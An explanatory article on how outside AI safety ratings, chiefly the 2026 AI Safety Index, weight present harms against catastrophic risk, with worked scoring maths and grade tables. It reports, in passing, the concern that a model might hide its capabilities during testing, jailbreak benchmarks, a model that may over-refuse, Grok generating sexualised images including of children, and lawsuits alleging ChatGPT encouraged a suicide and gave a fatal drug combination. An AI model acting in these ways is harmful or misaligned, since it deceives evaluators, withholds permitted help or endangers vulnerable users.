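# Safety Ratings of AI Companies: How Scorecards Combine Present Harms with Catastrophic Risk

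## What AI company safety ratings are

A company safety rating is a score or grade that an outside group gives to an AI developer as an organisation. Several non-profit groups publish them. The best known is the AI Safety Index (the Index) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. There have been four editions since December 2024. The latest, Summer 2026, came out on 7 July 2026 and gave letter grades to nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic came first with a C+.

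That one letter grade reflects both the damage that AI products already do and how well the company has prepared for catastrophes that have not happened.

### Rating a company and rating a model

A model is a single trained system. People can test models directly by asking them the same questions and counting each one's unsafe answers. A company usually has several models and products. It also has staff rules, a board, lobbyists and perhaps a military contract, which have no test scores.

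The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies on 37 indicators. Each indicator is one item of evidence, such as whether a company watermarks its models' output. Only four are benchmark results, meaning the scores of a company's main model on standard safety tests. Many of the others are about the company itself rather than its models, such as whether employees can safely report a danger or whether the company's legal structure allows it to put safety before profit.

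So a company and its models can receive different assessments. The reviewers for the Summer 2026 edition found Alibaba Cloud "stronger than expected" on benchmarks, but the company has published no policy on catastrophic risk and received an overall grade of D-. They praised the outside testing of OpenAI's models but objected that its leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, a rule that no model test would have revealed. Meta's whistleblower policy looked reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

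A school choosing a chatbot can learn something about the maker from a C+ safety rating, but little about how the chatbot will answer a thirteen-year-old. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* likewise says that the scores do not certify how safely any one model performs and are more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products.

### Present harms, catastrophic risks and their evidence

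Present-harm criteria cover damage that AI products do now. One is user privacy, or how well a company protects people's data from extraction or exposure by its models. Another is the record of major incidents, which covers publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm and the company's response to them. These include lawsuits alleging that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide. In the Index, both indicators belong to Current Harms, one of six domains, which are groups of indicators that each get their own grade.

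Catastrophic-risk criteria assess a company's preparation for mass-casualty misuse or loss of control over AI. One criterion is whether the company runs human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause real-world harm. No company had run one on the models covered in the Summer 2026 edition. Another criterion is whether the company has technical controls to catch a model acting against its developers' intentions while staff use it internally.

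Some indicators relate to both present harms and catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protection helps with both, and the institute lists military use of AI under Current Harms, although some military uses could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Any figure for how much of the Index concerns catastrophe therefore depends partly on how these indicators are classified.

Present harms and catastrophic risks differ more in the available evidence than in topic. The Future of Life Institute describes Current Harms as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Raters can assess these outcomes because products in use generate test results, court filings and news reports, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has not happened. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that older high-risk industries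 developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. They say AI developers may not be able to do the same because some harms could be global or irreversible, capabilities may improve faster than safeguards, and an advanced model might conceal what it can do during testing.

A rater can judge only what companies do and promise beforehand. Some of this evidence comes from evaluations, in which a company tests whether its model could, say, help with a cyberattack, and publishes the result. These tests measure the model's ability rather than harm. The rest is largely plans, especially the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Plans are weaker evidence because a company may not follow them. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting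 test results, despite committing in its framework to share them. They also note that a company may do more than it discloses and so get too low a score. Without independent audits, an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

Evidence about present harms is also incomplete. The institute concedes that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the damage because they miss many harms that are hard to count or attribute, such as effects on education or on users' independent thinking. A list of incidents also depends on how many people use a product and whether anyone sues.

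### How many scores become one

Statisticians call a single figure that combines many measures a composite indicator. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), mainly for people who rank countries. It sets out ten steps, but six operations are enough to understand a safety rating: choosing indicators, gathering evidence, scoring, weighting, averaging and attaching a label. We can illustrate them with an invented company, Norwick.

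Norwick's rater chooses eight indicators, six on present harms and two on preparation for catastrophe. The OECD advises choosing indicators based on what is desirable to measure rather than what is available, but safety raters often cannot follow this advice. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, cannot see what companies spend on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, so it looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead.

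Next the rater gathers evidence and finds gaps. Some gaps are accidental, but the OECD warns that data can also be missing because of the values themselves, as when rich households decline to report their income. A company's silence about safety may well be a gap of this second kind, and the rater has to decide how to score it. The French non-profit SaferAI gave xAI zero out of five in 2024 because xAI had published almost nothing on risk management, SaferAI's founder Siméon Campos told Chow (2024) in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Such a score shows that the rater found little evidence, not that the company's practices are bad.

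Suppose the rater then scores Norwick on the American school scale, as the Index does, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with pluses and minuses in between. Norwick gets 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 on present harms, an average of 3.5, and 1 and 0 on catastrophic risk, an average of 0.5.

If the rater gives the two domains equal weight, Norwick's overall score is (3.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 2.0, which is a C. A second rater with the same evidence and indicator scores averages all eight indicators directly, gets 22 / 8 = 2.75, and gives Norwick a B-.

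A criterion's implicit weight is the share of the final score it gets from the way scores are averaged, whether or not anyone chose that share. As the OECD puts it, equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'". Both raters have therefore set how much catastrophe counts, though they may not have thought about it. The first method gives the domains equal weight, but each catastrophe indicator accounts for 25 per cent of the total and each present-harm indicator for about 8. In the second method, present harms make up 75 per cent of the result because six of the eight indicators measure them.

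Now take another invented company, Ostrand, which scores exactly 2 on every indicator. It also gets a C when the domains are weighted equally. The first company is good in one domain and very poor in another, while Ostrand is middling throughout, but someone who sees only the letter grade can't tell them apart. This happens because an average lets a good score in one domain make up for a bad score in another, a property called compensation. The weights determine how much a gain in one domain offsets a loss in another. With equally weighted domains, a one-point gain on present harms cancels a one-point loss on catastrophic risk. If the eight indicators are averaged directly instead, the same gain cancels a three-point loss.

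Other ways of combining the same scores let a high score in one domain compensate less for a low score in the other. A geometric mean multiplies the two domain scores and takes the square root, which pulls the result towards the lower score. A rater could also use only the lower score, which allows no compensation. In the table, a company gets the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches.

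| Way of combining | Norwick | Ostrand |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two domains | 2.0 (C) | 2.0 (C) |
| Average of the eight indicators | 2.75 (B-) | 2.0 (C) |
| Geometric mean of the two domains | 1.32 (D+) | 2.0 (C) |
| Worst domain | 0.5 (F) | 2.0 (C) |

Norwick moves from a B- to an F without any change in its conduct. The method also affects how much a company gains by improving. Half a point more in either domain would raise Norwick's simple average to 2.25, so that method gives it no extra reason to work on its weaker domain. Under the geometric mean, half a point more on catastrophic risk would raise its score to 1.87, while half a point more on present harms would raise it only to 1.41.

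The institute averages domain scores to get the Index's overall grade, so a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. Whether it should is more a question of values than of statistics. The OECD suggests that neither an arithmetic nor a geometric mean is suitable when goals are equally legitimate and success in one cannot replace success in another. Its example is economic performance gained at the expense of social cohesion or the environment. Similarly, good watermarking does not seem to make up for the lack of a plan against loss of control.

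### Who publishes the ratings, and why

In October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended practices for developers of the most advanced AI, and six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. In a forerunner of the safety ratings, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the recommended practices and found that the companies fell short.

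Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on that review, launched the website AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. It listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and scored the companies against the list. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. Stein-Perlman (2025) gives the motive on the site's home page as a worry that powerful future AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A scorecard redone from scratch later replaced the original, and the last update recorded by the Future of Life Institute was in September 2025.

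SaferAI followed on 2 October 2024 with ratings of six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2. Campos told Chow that the ratings were meant to fill a gap while governments made no such assessments, and hoped that companies would borrow principles from nuclear power and aviation. SaferAI's main funders at the time were the non-profit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The group now rates only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who did that later work for SaferAI, expect public scores to work mainly through reputation, which matters to a company when it recruits staff or deals with regulators. They add that once one company has made a commitment, its rivals find it harder to call that commitment impractical.

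For the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), seven reviewers graded six companies on 42 indicators. The United Nations University dates this edition to 11 December 2024, but the institute's own list of past editions has it under November. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. On 17 July 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the Summer 2025 edition, which added DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud had joined by the Winter 2025 edition in early December, and the French company Mistral was added in the Summer 2026 edition.

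In its two-page summary of that last edition, the Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that the Index should counterbalance this by making safety practices visible and comparable, thereby "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This advocacy does not make the grades wrong, but it shows in the choice of indicators. One of the 37 is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, so a company can lose credit for safety by rejecting that policy.

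There is little evidence so far that the pressure works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions. He took responses from more than half of them as a sign that they care. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, but xAI, which had responded to earlier surveys, did not.

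## How the AI Safety Index turns 37 indicators into one grade

Seven outside reviewers set the grades in the Summer 2026 edition. Each reviewer read the evidence on a whole domain and gave every company a single letter grade for it. They did not grade the 37 indicators one by one, though Axios describes them as assigning grades across the indicators. The Future of Life Institute then averaged the letters, first across reviewers and then across the six domains. No explicit step balances present harms against catastrophic risk. The balance follows from how the institute defined the domains, and readers can work it out from the published table.

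### From evidence to grades

Besides Current Harms, the index has five domains, three of which concern catastrophic risk. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs, or lets outsiders run, for dangerous abilities in its current main model. Safety Frameworks covers any safety framework the company has published. Existential Safety covers the company's preparation for future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, including research on keeping such systems under control. The other two domains concern both current harms and catastrophic risk. Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, and Information Sharing covers what a company publishes and how it deals with governments.

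Staff at the institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it was already public, including research papers, benchmark results, news stories, interviews with executives and the reports that companies release with their models. On 20 April the institute also emailed the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. The survey had 35 questions according to the method section and 34 according to its own introduction, and 16 of them were about whistleblowing. Companies could skip questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and the institute published their answers in full after grading.

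The staff then sorted the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain. Each sheet defines the domain's indicators, explains why they matter, lists related laws and shows the findings on the nine companies side by side. In the row on biological and chemical weapons, for example, OpenAI's cell lists nine kinds of test on its model GPT-5.5, while DeepSeek's reads "Not Mentioned". The institute cannot check most of what companies report about themselves, so it assumes their official reports are true.

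The reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Five of the reviewers are academics who work on AI itself: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute assigned domains by expertise, so not every reviewer graded every domain.

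Each sheet ends by briefly describing the standard for each grade from A to F. In Existential Safety, a B requires a strategy likely to prevent catastrophe, a C requires only general preparation and some research, and an F means the company has no credible strategy. These standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A.

Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. A reviewer who thinks that human uplift trials matter more than rewards for reporting bugs can give the trials more weight without saying how much. The institute wants experts to use their judgement, but concedes that this discretion makes it harder to keep grading consistent across reviewers and domains.

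Some of the reviewers' comments support this. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published very little about whistleblowing. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation there. Military use of AI is an indicator for all nine companies, and at least six of them have sought defence work, but the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic.

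The institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C in the table could therefore mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that they disagreed widely. These are the results:

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
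| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

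Two decimal places make these scores look more precise than seven people's letter grades can be. Suppose all seven graded a domain and one raised a company from a C to a C+, a step of 0.3. The domain score would rise by 0.3 / 7, or about 0.04, and the overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.007. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud is 0.01, so one reviewer's change of mind about one domain could nearly erase it. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, which three reviewers could have made up by giving it a D- instead of an F in a single domain.

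### Where each letter begins

On the Index's scale, a plus adds 0.3 to a letter's value and a minus subtracts 0.3. The Future of Life Institute calls these values "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company must reach a letter's value to earn that letter. Overall scores in the Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and latest editions confirm this.

| Letter | Lowest score | Published overall scores with this letter |
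|---|---|---|
| C+ | 2.3 | 2.31, 2.64, 2.66, 2.67 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.01, 2.10, 2.28 |
| C- | 1.7 | 1.76 |
| D+ | 1.3 | 1.32 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.02, 1.06, 1.23 |
| D- | 0.7 | 0.87, 0.88, 0.98 |
| F | 0 | 0.33, 0.37, 0.47, 0.62, 0.65 |

The institute rounds scores down, so a 0.98 earned a D- even though it is almost a D. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B-, OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ and xAI's 0.65 a D-. The rounding convention therefore determines whether Anthropic becomes the first company to rise above a C+ and whether xAI is one of three companies with failing grades. The results text of the full report mistakenly calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+, while the grade table and the two-page summary give a C, which fits the cut-offs.

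The domain letters are also rounded down, as Z.ai's row shows. Its six letters are worth 0, 1.7, 0.7, 0, 0 and 1.0, which add up to 3.4. But its overall score of 0.88 means that its six domain scores add up to about 5.28, or 1.88 more. Rounding to the nearest letter could account for at most 1.5 points of that gap (0.35 for each of the three Fs and 0.15 for each of the other letters), while rounding down could account for up to 3.0. For each of the other eight companies, the letter values also add up to less than the total implied by the published overall score.

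An F therefore covers every domain score from 0 to 0.69, about twice the range of most other letters. A company can get an F even if a reviewer gave it a D-, which raises its average above zero. To match the companies' overall scores, Z.ai's three Fs must average between 0.33 and 0.63, and xAI's three between 0.10 and 0.40.

This explains why Z.ai has a higher overall score than Alibaba Cloud in the table, even though they have the same letters in five domains and Alibaba Cloud has a better one in Governance and Accountability. The difference must come from points that the letters don't show.

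### How much each kind of risk counts

The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of it. The last column below shows how much each indicator would count if reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally.

| Domain | Main concern | Share of score | Indicators | Share per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | Present harms | 1/6 | 9 | 1/54 (1.9%) |
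| Risk Assessment | Catastrophic risk | 1/6 | 6 | 1/36 (2.8%) |
| Safety Frameworks | Catastrophic risk | 1/6 | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Existential Safety | Catastrophic risk | 1/6 | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Governance and Accountability | Both | 1/6 | 4 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Information Sharing | Both | 1/6 | 10 | 1/60 (1.7%) |

Present harms thus have an implicit weight of at least 1/6, and catastrophic risk has at least 1/2. The two mixed domains make up the remaining third. If half of each mixed domain's weight is assigned to each kind of risk, present harms have 1/3 of the total weight and catastrophic risk has 2/3.

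Even that probably overstates the weight of present harms, because none of the fourteen indicators in the two mixed domains is only about those harms. Information Sharing includes indicators on whether leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk and whether the company signed the commitments on severe risks from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

A company with an A in Current Harms and zero in every other domain would score 4.0 / 6 = 0.67 overall, an F. A company with an A in each of the three catastrophic-risk domains and zero in the rest would score 2.0, a C. Current Harms makes up too little of the overall score for a high grade there to offset much weakness in other domains.

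The way indicators are grouped into domains also gives some narrow topics a lot of weight. Three of the four Governance and Accountability indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. With equal weights within each domain, whistleblowing makes up 1/8 of the overall score. All nine Current Harms indicators together make up 1/6, and the four that are benchmarks make up only about 7 per cent.

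For the same reason, adding indicators to a domain does not increase its share of the score. In this edition, the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on major incidents and one on military use. The domain's share stayed at 1/6, so each of the seven older indicators fell from 1/42 of the score to 1/54. If the institute had averaged all 37 indicators directly, Current Harms would have made up 24 per cent of the score and the three catastrophic-risk domains together 38 per cent.

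The figures for single indicators hold only if reviewers weight the indicators equally. But a reviewer can let one scandal decide a domain grade, and nobody outside the panel can see when that happens. The domain shares are more reliable because the institute applies them itself.

A domain's share also differs from its effect on the ranking. Existential Safety, the domain closest to the institute's main concern, is much of the reason all the overall grades are low, but it does little to separate the companies, because its best grade is a D+ and six companies have an F. The letter grades put Anthropic 2.43 points ahead of last-placed Mistral overall. Existential Safety accounts for 0.22 points of that lead, and Governance and Accountability accounts for 0.50.

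### The ranking with other weights

Readers who disagree with these weights can try others. The next table converts the domain letter grades back into numbers, with a B- as 2.7 and an F as 0. The "all six" column applies the official method to those numbers. The last three columns leave out the two mixed domains and rank the companies on Current Harms alone, on the average of the three catastrophic-risk domains, and on a score that weights those two equally.

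| Company | All six domains | Current Harms alone | Catastrophic risk alone | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.7 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.0 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.0 | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 1.7 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
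| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay in the top three under any weighting of the domains, even though the letter grades don't show the exact scores. The other companies come closest on Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a C- and the lowest grade among the top three is a C. A C is at least 2.0 and a C- is below 2.0, so Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would still trail if Current Harms were the only domain counted.

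Changing the weights reorders the middle of the table. Meta is fourth both in the official ranking and on catastrophic risk alone, but it falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud when Current Harms gets half the weight. Both companies have a C- in Current Harms, well above Meta's D-, but neither has published its own safety framework. xAI is joint last on Current Harms, but it rises from seventh in the official ranking to fifth on catastrophic risk alone because it has a safety framework and has published some test results.

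These mid-table swaps are less certain than two-decimal scores make them look, because an F can stand for any score from 0 to 0.69. The official scores narrow the range because they fix the sum of each company's six domain scores. Meta's letter grades add up to 6.3 and its domain scores to about 7.92, a difference of 1.62 points. The two mixed domains can account for at most 0.8 of these points, so the rest must come from the four domains used here. With half the weight on each kind of risk, Meta's true score therefore lies between 0.99 and 1.22. The same method gives 1.05 to 1.25 for Alibaba Cloud and 1.11 to 1.38 for Z.ai. These ranges overlap, but Z.ai probably does overtake Meta, while Alibaba Cloud and Meta are close to a tie.

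On catastrophic risk alone, xAI's true score is between 0.57 and 0.97, compared with 0.43 to 0.80 for Z.ai and 0.31 to 0.61 for Alibaba Cloud. xAI's fifth place is therefore likely but not certain. DeepSeek's small lead over xAI in the last column is well within the error.

Anthropic's first place is also less secure on catastrophic risk alone than it appears from the letter grades. Its true score is between 2.10 and 2.32, and OpenAI's is between 2.03 and 2.33. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic led every domain except Risk Assessment, which OpenAI led. OpenAI would therefore come first on catastrophic risk only if its lead in Risk Assessment were larger than Anthropic's leads in Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety combined, which is possible but unlikely. With half the weight on Current Harms, Anthropic is clearly first.

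The weights therefore matter most for companies whose record is much better on one kind of risk than on the other. For the leaders, changing the weights mostly changes their scores without changing their order.

### Does the institute reward agreement with itself?

Because the institute also campaigns on AI policy, two of its Information Sharing indicators are open to the objection that they score companies on whether they cooperate and agree with it. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other, on prohibiting superintelligence, records whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025.

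With equal weights, each of the two indicators counts for 1/60 of the overall score. Raising a company's grade on one of them from F to A adds 4.0 / 60, or about 0.07, to its score. Doing so on both adds about 0.13, which is less than half the distance between most neighbouring letter grades. A change of that size could not lift Meta to third place or put Anthropic behind OpenAI.

But 0.07 is enough to change the grade of a company close to a cut-off. By this calculation, answering the survey would have raised xAI from 0.65 to 0.72, which is a D-. Google DeepMind would have dropped from a C to a C- and Meta from a D+ to a D if they had not answered. OpenAI would have received a C+ if it had endorsed the statement. Such small differences in score are more likely to affect headlines about failing grades than the ranking.

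In practice the effect was probably smaller. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. At equal weight, full credit for both indicators would have put Z.ai 0.8 points ahead in Information Sharing, but both companies got a D, so their domain scores differ by less than 0.3. Alibaba Cloud would have needed a sizeable advantage on other indicators to close the gap, and the evidence shows only a modest one, for helping to draft China's binding standard for labelling AI-generated content. The reviewers therefore seem to have given each of the two indicators less than a tenth of the domain's weight. Anthropic also got a B+ in this domain, the highest grade in the table, although none of its leaders had signed the statement.

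The information a company supplies in the survey can raise its score, most clearly on whistleblowing policies. The institute scores these policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously, and gives a zero wherever it finds no information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but it had described its arrangements in the institute's surveys and averaged 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic, which publishes its policy and averaged 5.7. xAI averaged 1.0, based on answers it had given for the previous edition. Rewarding disclosure is reasonable, but a company that does not want to deal with a campaigning group may get no credit for practices it actually has.

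The institute's policy views also enter through the grading scale. To earn an A in Information Sharing, a company must publicly argue for stronger safety and accountability standards, including to legislators. A company gets an F if its messaging "actively undermines safety regulation". Two more indicators cover lobbying on safety laws and leaders' willingness to talk about extreme risks, so with the survey and the statement, four of the domain's ten indicators involve policy views. If all ten have equal weight, moving those four from the lowest score to the highest would raise the overall score by 0.27, nearly a full step between grades.

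These two differ from the survey and the statement, however, because a company's efforts to weaken safety laws are some evidence of its priorities even for readers with no sympathy for the institute. Someone who thinks those laws are bad would want to discount this part of the score.

The institute answers the charge of bias by saying that outside reviewers do the grading. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), its press release for the Winter 2025 edition, attributes the grades to an independent panel of leading experts. According to the full report, the institute chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", and the two-page summary adds that they volunteered. The reviewers work from written standards, and the institute publishes the evidence they saw, so a company or critic can dispute a particular entry.

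The results give this defence some support, since the panel gave Z.ai an F in Existential Safety even though the company's chief executive endorsed the institute's preferred policy.

The reviewers' independence is limited because the institute picks them, and some hold strong public views close to its own. On the edition's web page, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel of stern reviewers would probably lower everyone's grades without changing the order much. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than claims about the level of the grades, such as "no company earned a B", which depend more on who sat on the panel.

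The reviewers also have no say in how the institute combines their grades. The institute chose the six domains and weighted them equally, which affects the overall grades far more than the survey and the statement do. It says it included existential risk strategy because experts consider it a pressing need, although leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Without the Existential Safety domain, the same grades would give Anthropic between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, and OpenAI about 2.4, a C+.

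## The Current Harms grade and the case of xAI

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, got an F for Current Harms in both of the last two editions of the Index. Between those editions Grok produced sexualised images on a huge scale, some of them of children, while xAI's scores rose on three of the four benchmarks in the domain. The two Fs look alike but rest on different evidence. OpenAI's grade in the same domain has gone from a D+ to a B, down to a C- and back up to a C. Some of these movements reflect what the companies did, and others reflect changes in what the Future of Life Institute measures.

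### What the domain covers

Four of the nine indicators in the Summer 2026 edition are benchmark results. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests of whether a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), avoids social stereotypes, and refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. AIR-Bench, which the institute also credits to Stanford, scores a model on the share it refuses of 5,694 requests that violate regulations or company policies, on subjects from cyberattacks to child sexual abuse material. TrustLLM, from 45 research institutions, tests truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics by having the model classify and write text.

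The fourth set comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It tests whether a model can withstand attempts to hijack it, refuse dangerous questions about viruses, judge how likely its own answers are to be right, stay honest under pressure, and avoid deception and needless harm in text-based games. Lower scores are better on this set, whereas a perfect score on each of the first three benchmarks is 1.

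Some of these items concern catastrophic misuse as much as present harm. Experts chose the virology questions because the answers could help someone do exceptional damage, and AIR-Bench includes requests for help with cyberattacks. A fifth indicator, on fine-tuning, covers whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, which anyone can do once a company has published the weights. If all nine indicators have equal weight, counting that indicator under catastrophic risk would cut the domain's contribution to present harms from 16.7 to 14.8 per cent of the overall score.

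xAI also did surprisingly well on the virology questions, the item most directly about biological misuse. It scored 43.9, close to Anthropic's 42.3 and far better than OpenAI's 84.0 or Google DeepMind's 99.5, even though xAI got an F in the domain and those two companies each got a C.

Some of the benchmarks are more informative than others. TrustLLM barely separates the companies, since seven of the eight with a score are between 0.57 and 0.62. AIR-Bench rewards only refusal, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Z.ai's model has the highest AIR-Bench score, 0.94, but by far the lowest score, 0.46, on the HELM test of whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, which may mean that it refuses too much.

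Google DeepMind's HELM Safety average of 0.87 is correct only if it excludes the test on stereotypes, for which the institute's table shows 0.00. Including that test would lower the average to 0.70. The zero is probably a technical fault, because the company's previous model scored 0.96 and the scoring accepts only exact matches. Meta's new model had no score on any of the four benchmarks, so the company's D- is based entirely on the other five indicators.

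Two of those five are watermarking and user privacy. Google DeepMind watermarks both text and images, while the institute found no watermark on xAI's text or images. The companies differ less on privacy, because all nine now train on ordinary users' conversations by default. A company that publishes its best model's weights gets credit on privacy, because customers can then run the model on their own machines, but loses credit on the fine-tuning indicator, because they can also remove its safeguards.

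The last two indicators are major incidents and military use. For military use, reviewers consider what a company supplies to armed forces and what limits it sets.

### OpenAI's grade and the changing indicators

The list of indicators and OpenAI's grade have both changed in every edition. The table gives exact domain scores where the institute published them.

| Edition | Indicators | Main changes | OpenAI's grade |
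|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 9 | First list, with carbon offsets and data crawling | D+ (1.68) |
| Summer 2025 | 8 | Carbon offsets and data crawling removed, HELM Safety added, new attack tests | B |
| Winter 2025 | 7 | Center for AI Safety tests replace two attack tests | C- (1.77) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | Major incidents and military use added | C |

OpenAI's rise from D+ to B is hard to interpret. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) criticised OpenAI's models as particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. For the next edition, the institute replaced both jailbreak rankings and assessed a newer OpenAI model, o3. In one of the new tests, a public contest run with Britain's AI Security Institute, attackers succeeded in 2.46 per cent of their chats with o3, against 1.45 per cent for Anthropic's model and 5.90 per cent for Meta's. OpenAI may have built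 a more robust model, but the change of tests makes it impossible to say how much any improvement contributed to the higher grade.

The fall to a C- is more informative because several indicators stayed the same. OpenAI's HELM Safety score was 0.98 in both 2025 editions. Its AIR-Bench score rose from 0.85 to 0.93, and its TrustLLM score fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. The Future of Life Institute had dropped the two attack tests because it could not repeat them on new models, but OpenAI came second of eight on the tests that replaced them. A reader would not expect a much lower grade from these results.

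Stricter grading explains some of OpenAI's fall. Its earlier B required a score of at least 3.0, so it lost at least 1.23 points. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which faced the same new tests and the same panel, fell by less than 0.6 each, and Anthropic had a separate reason to fall because it began training on users' conversations by default in August 2025. More than half a point of OpenAI's fall therefore probably came from something specific to OpenAI.

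Two events fit. OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models without protection against tampering, which counts against it on fine-tuning. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, also sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. The Future of Life Institute labels this case 2026, but its bibliography lists a newspaper article from 29 August 2025 that quotes the family's lawyer, so the case was public about ten weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence for its Winter 2025 edition.

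That edition had no indicator for incidents, yet it recommended that OpenAI do more to prevent suicide and "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". At least some of the panel evidently had such cases in mind. Reviewers can consider an event before the institute creates an indicator for it, so comparing lists of indicators will not fully explain a change in grade.

Three people probably graded Current Harms in Winter 2025, since all eight scores match an average of three letter grades. xAI's 0.57, for example, is 1.7 / 3, which could come from a D, a D- and an F, or from a C- and two Fs. Six or seven graders could have produced the same eight scores only by coincidence, and three was the minimum the institute accepted. With three graders, one person who changes a company's grade by a whole letter changes its domain score by 0.33.

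OpenAI's score had to rise only 0.23, from 1.77, to earn a C in the Summer 2026 edition, so a single reviewer could account for the improvement. Two members of the panel had left by then and one had joined. OpenAI's average on the Center for AI Safety tests had also improved, from 51.8 to 42.3. Its grade rose even though the new incidents indicator listed several deaths. If reviewers had already marked OpenAI down for the lawsuits in Winter 2025, making incidents a formal indicator would have added less than it appears to.

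### Wrongful-death suits as rating evidence

The incidents sheet describes two lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths. One is the Raine case. In the other, a Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with a benzodiazepine, and that the resulting overdose killed him. They also allege that OpenAI had removed safeguards that would have ended such conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has since updated the version he used.

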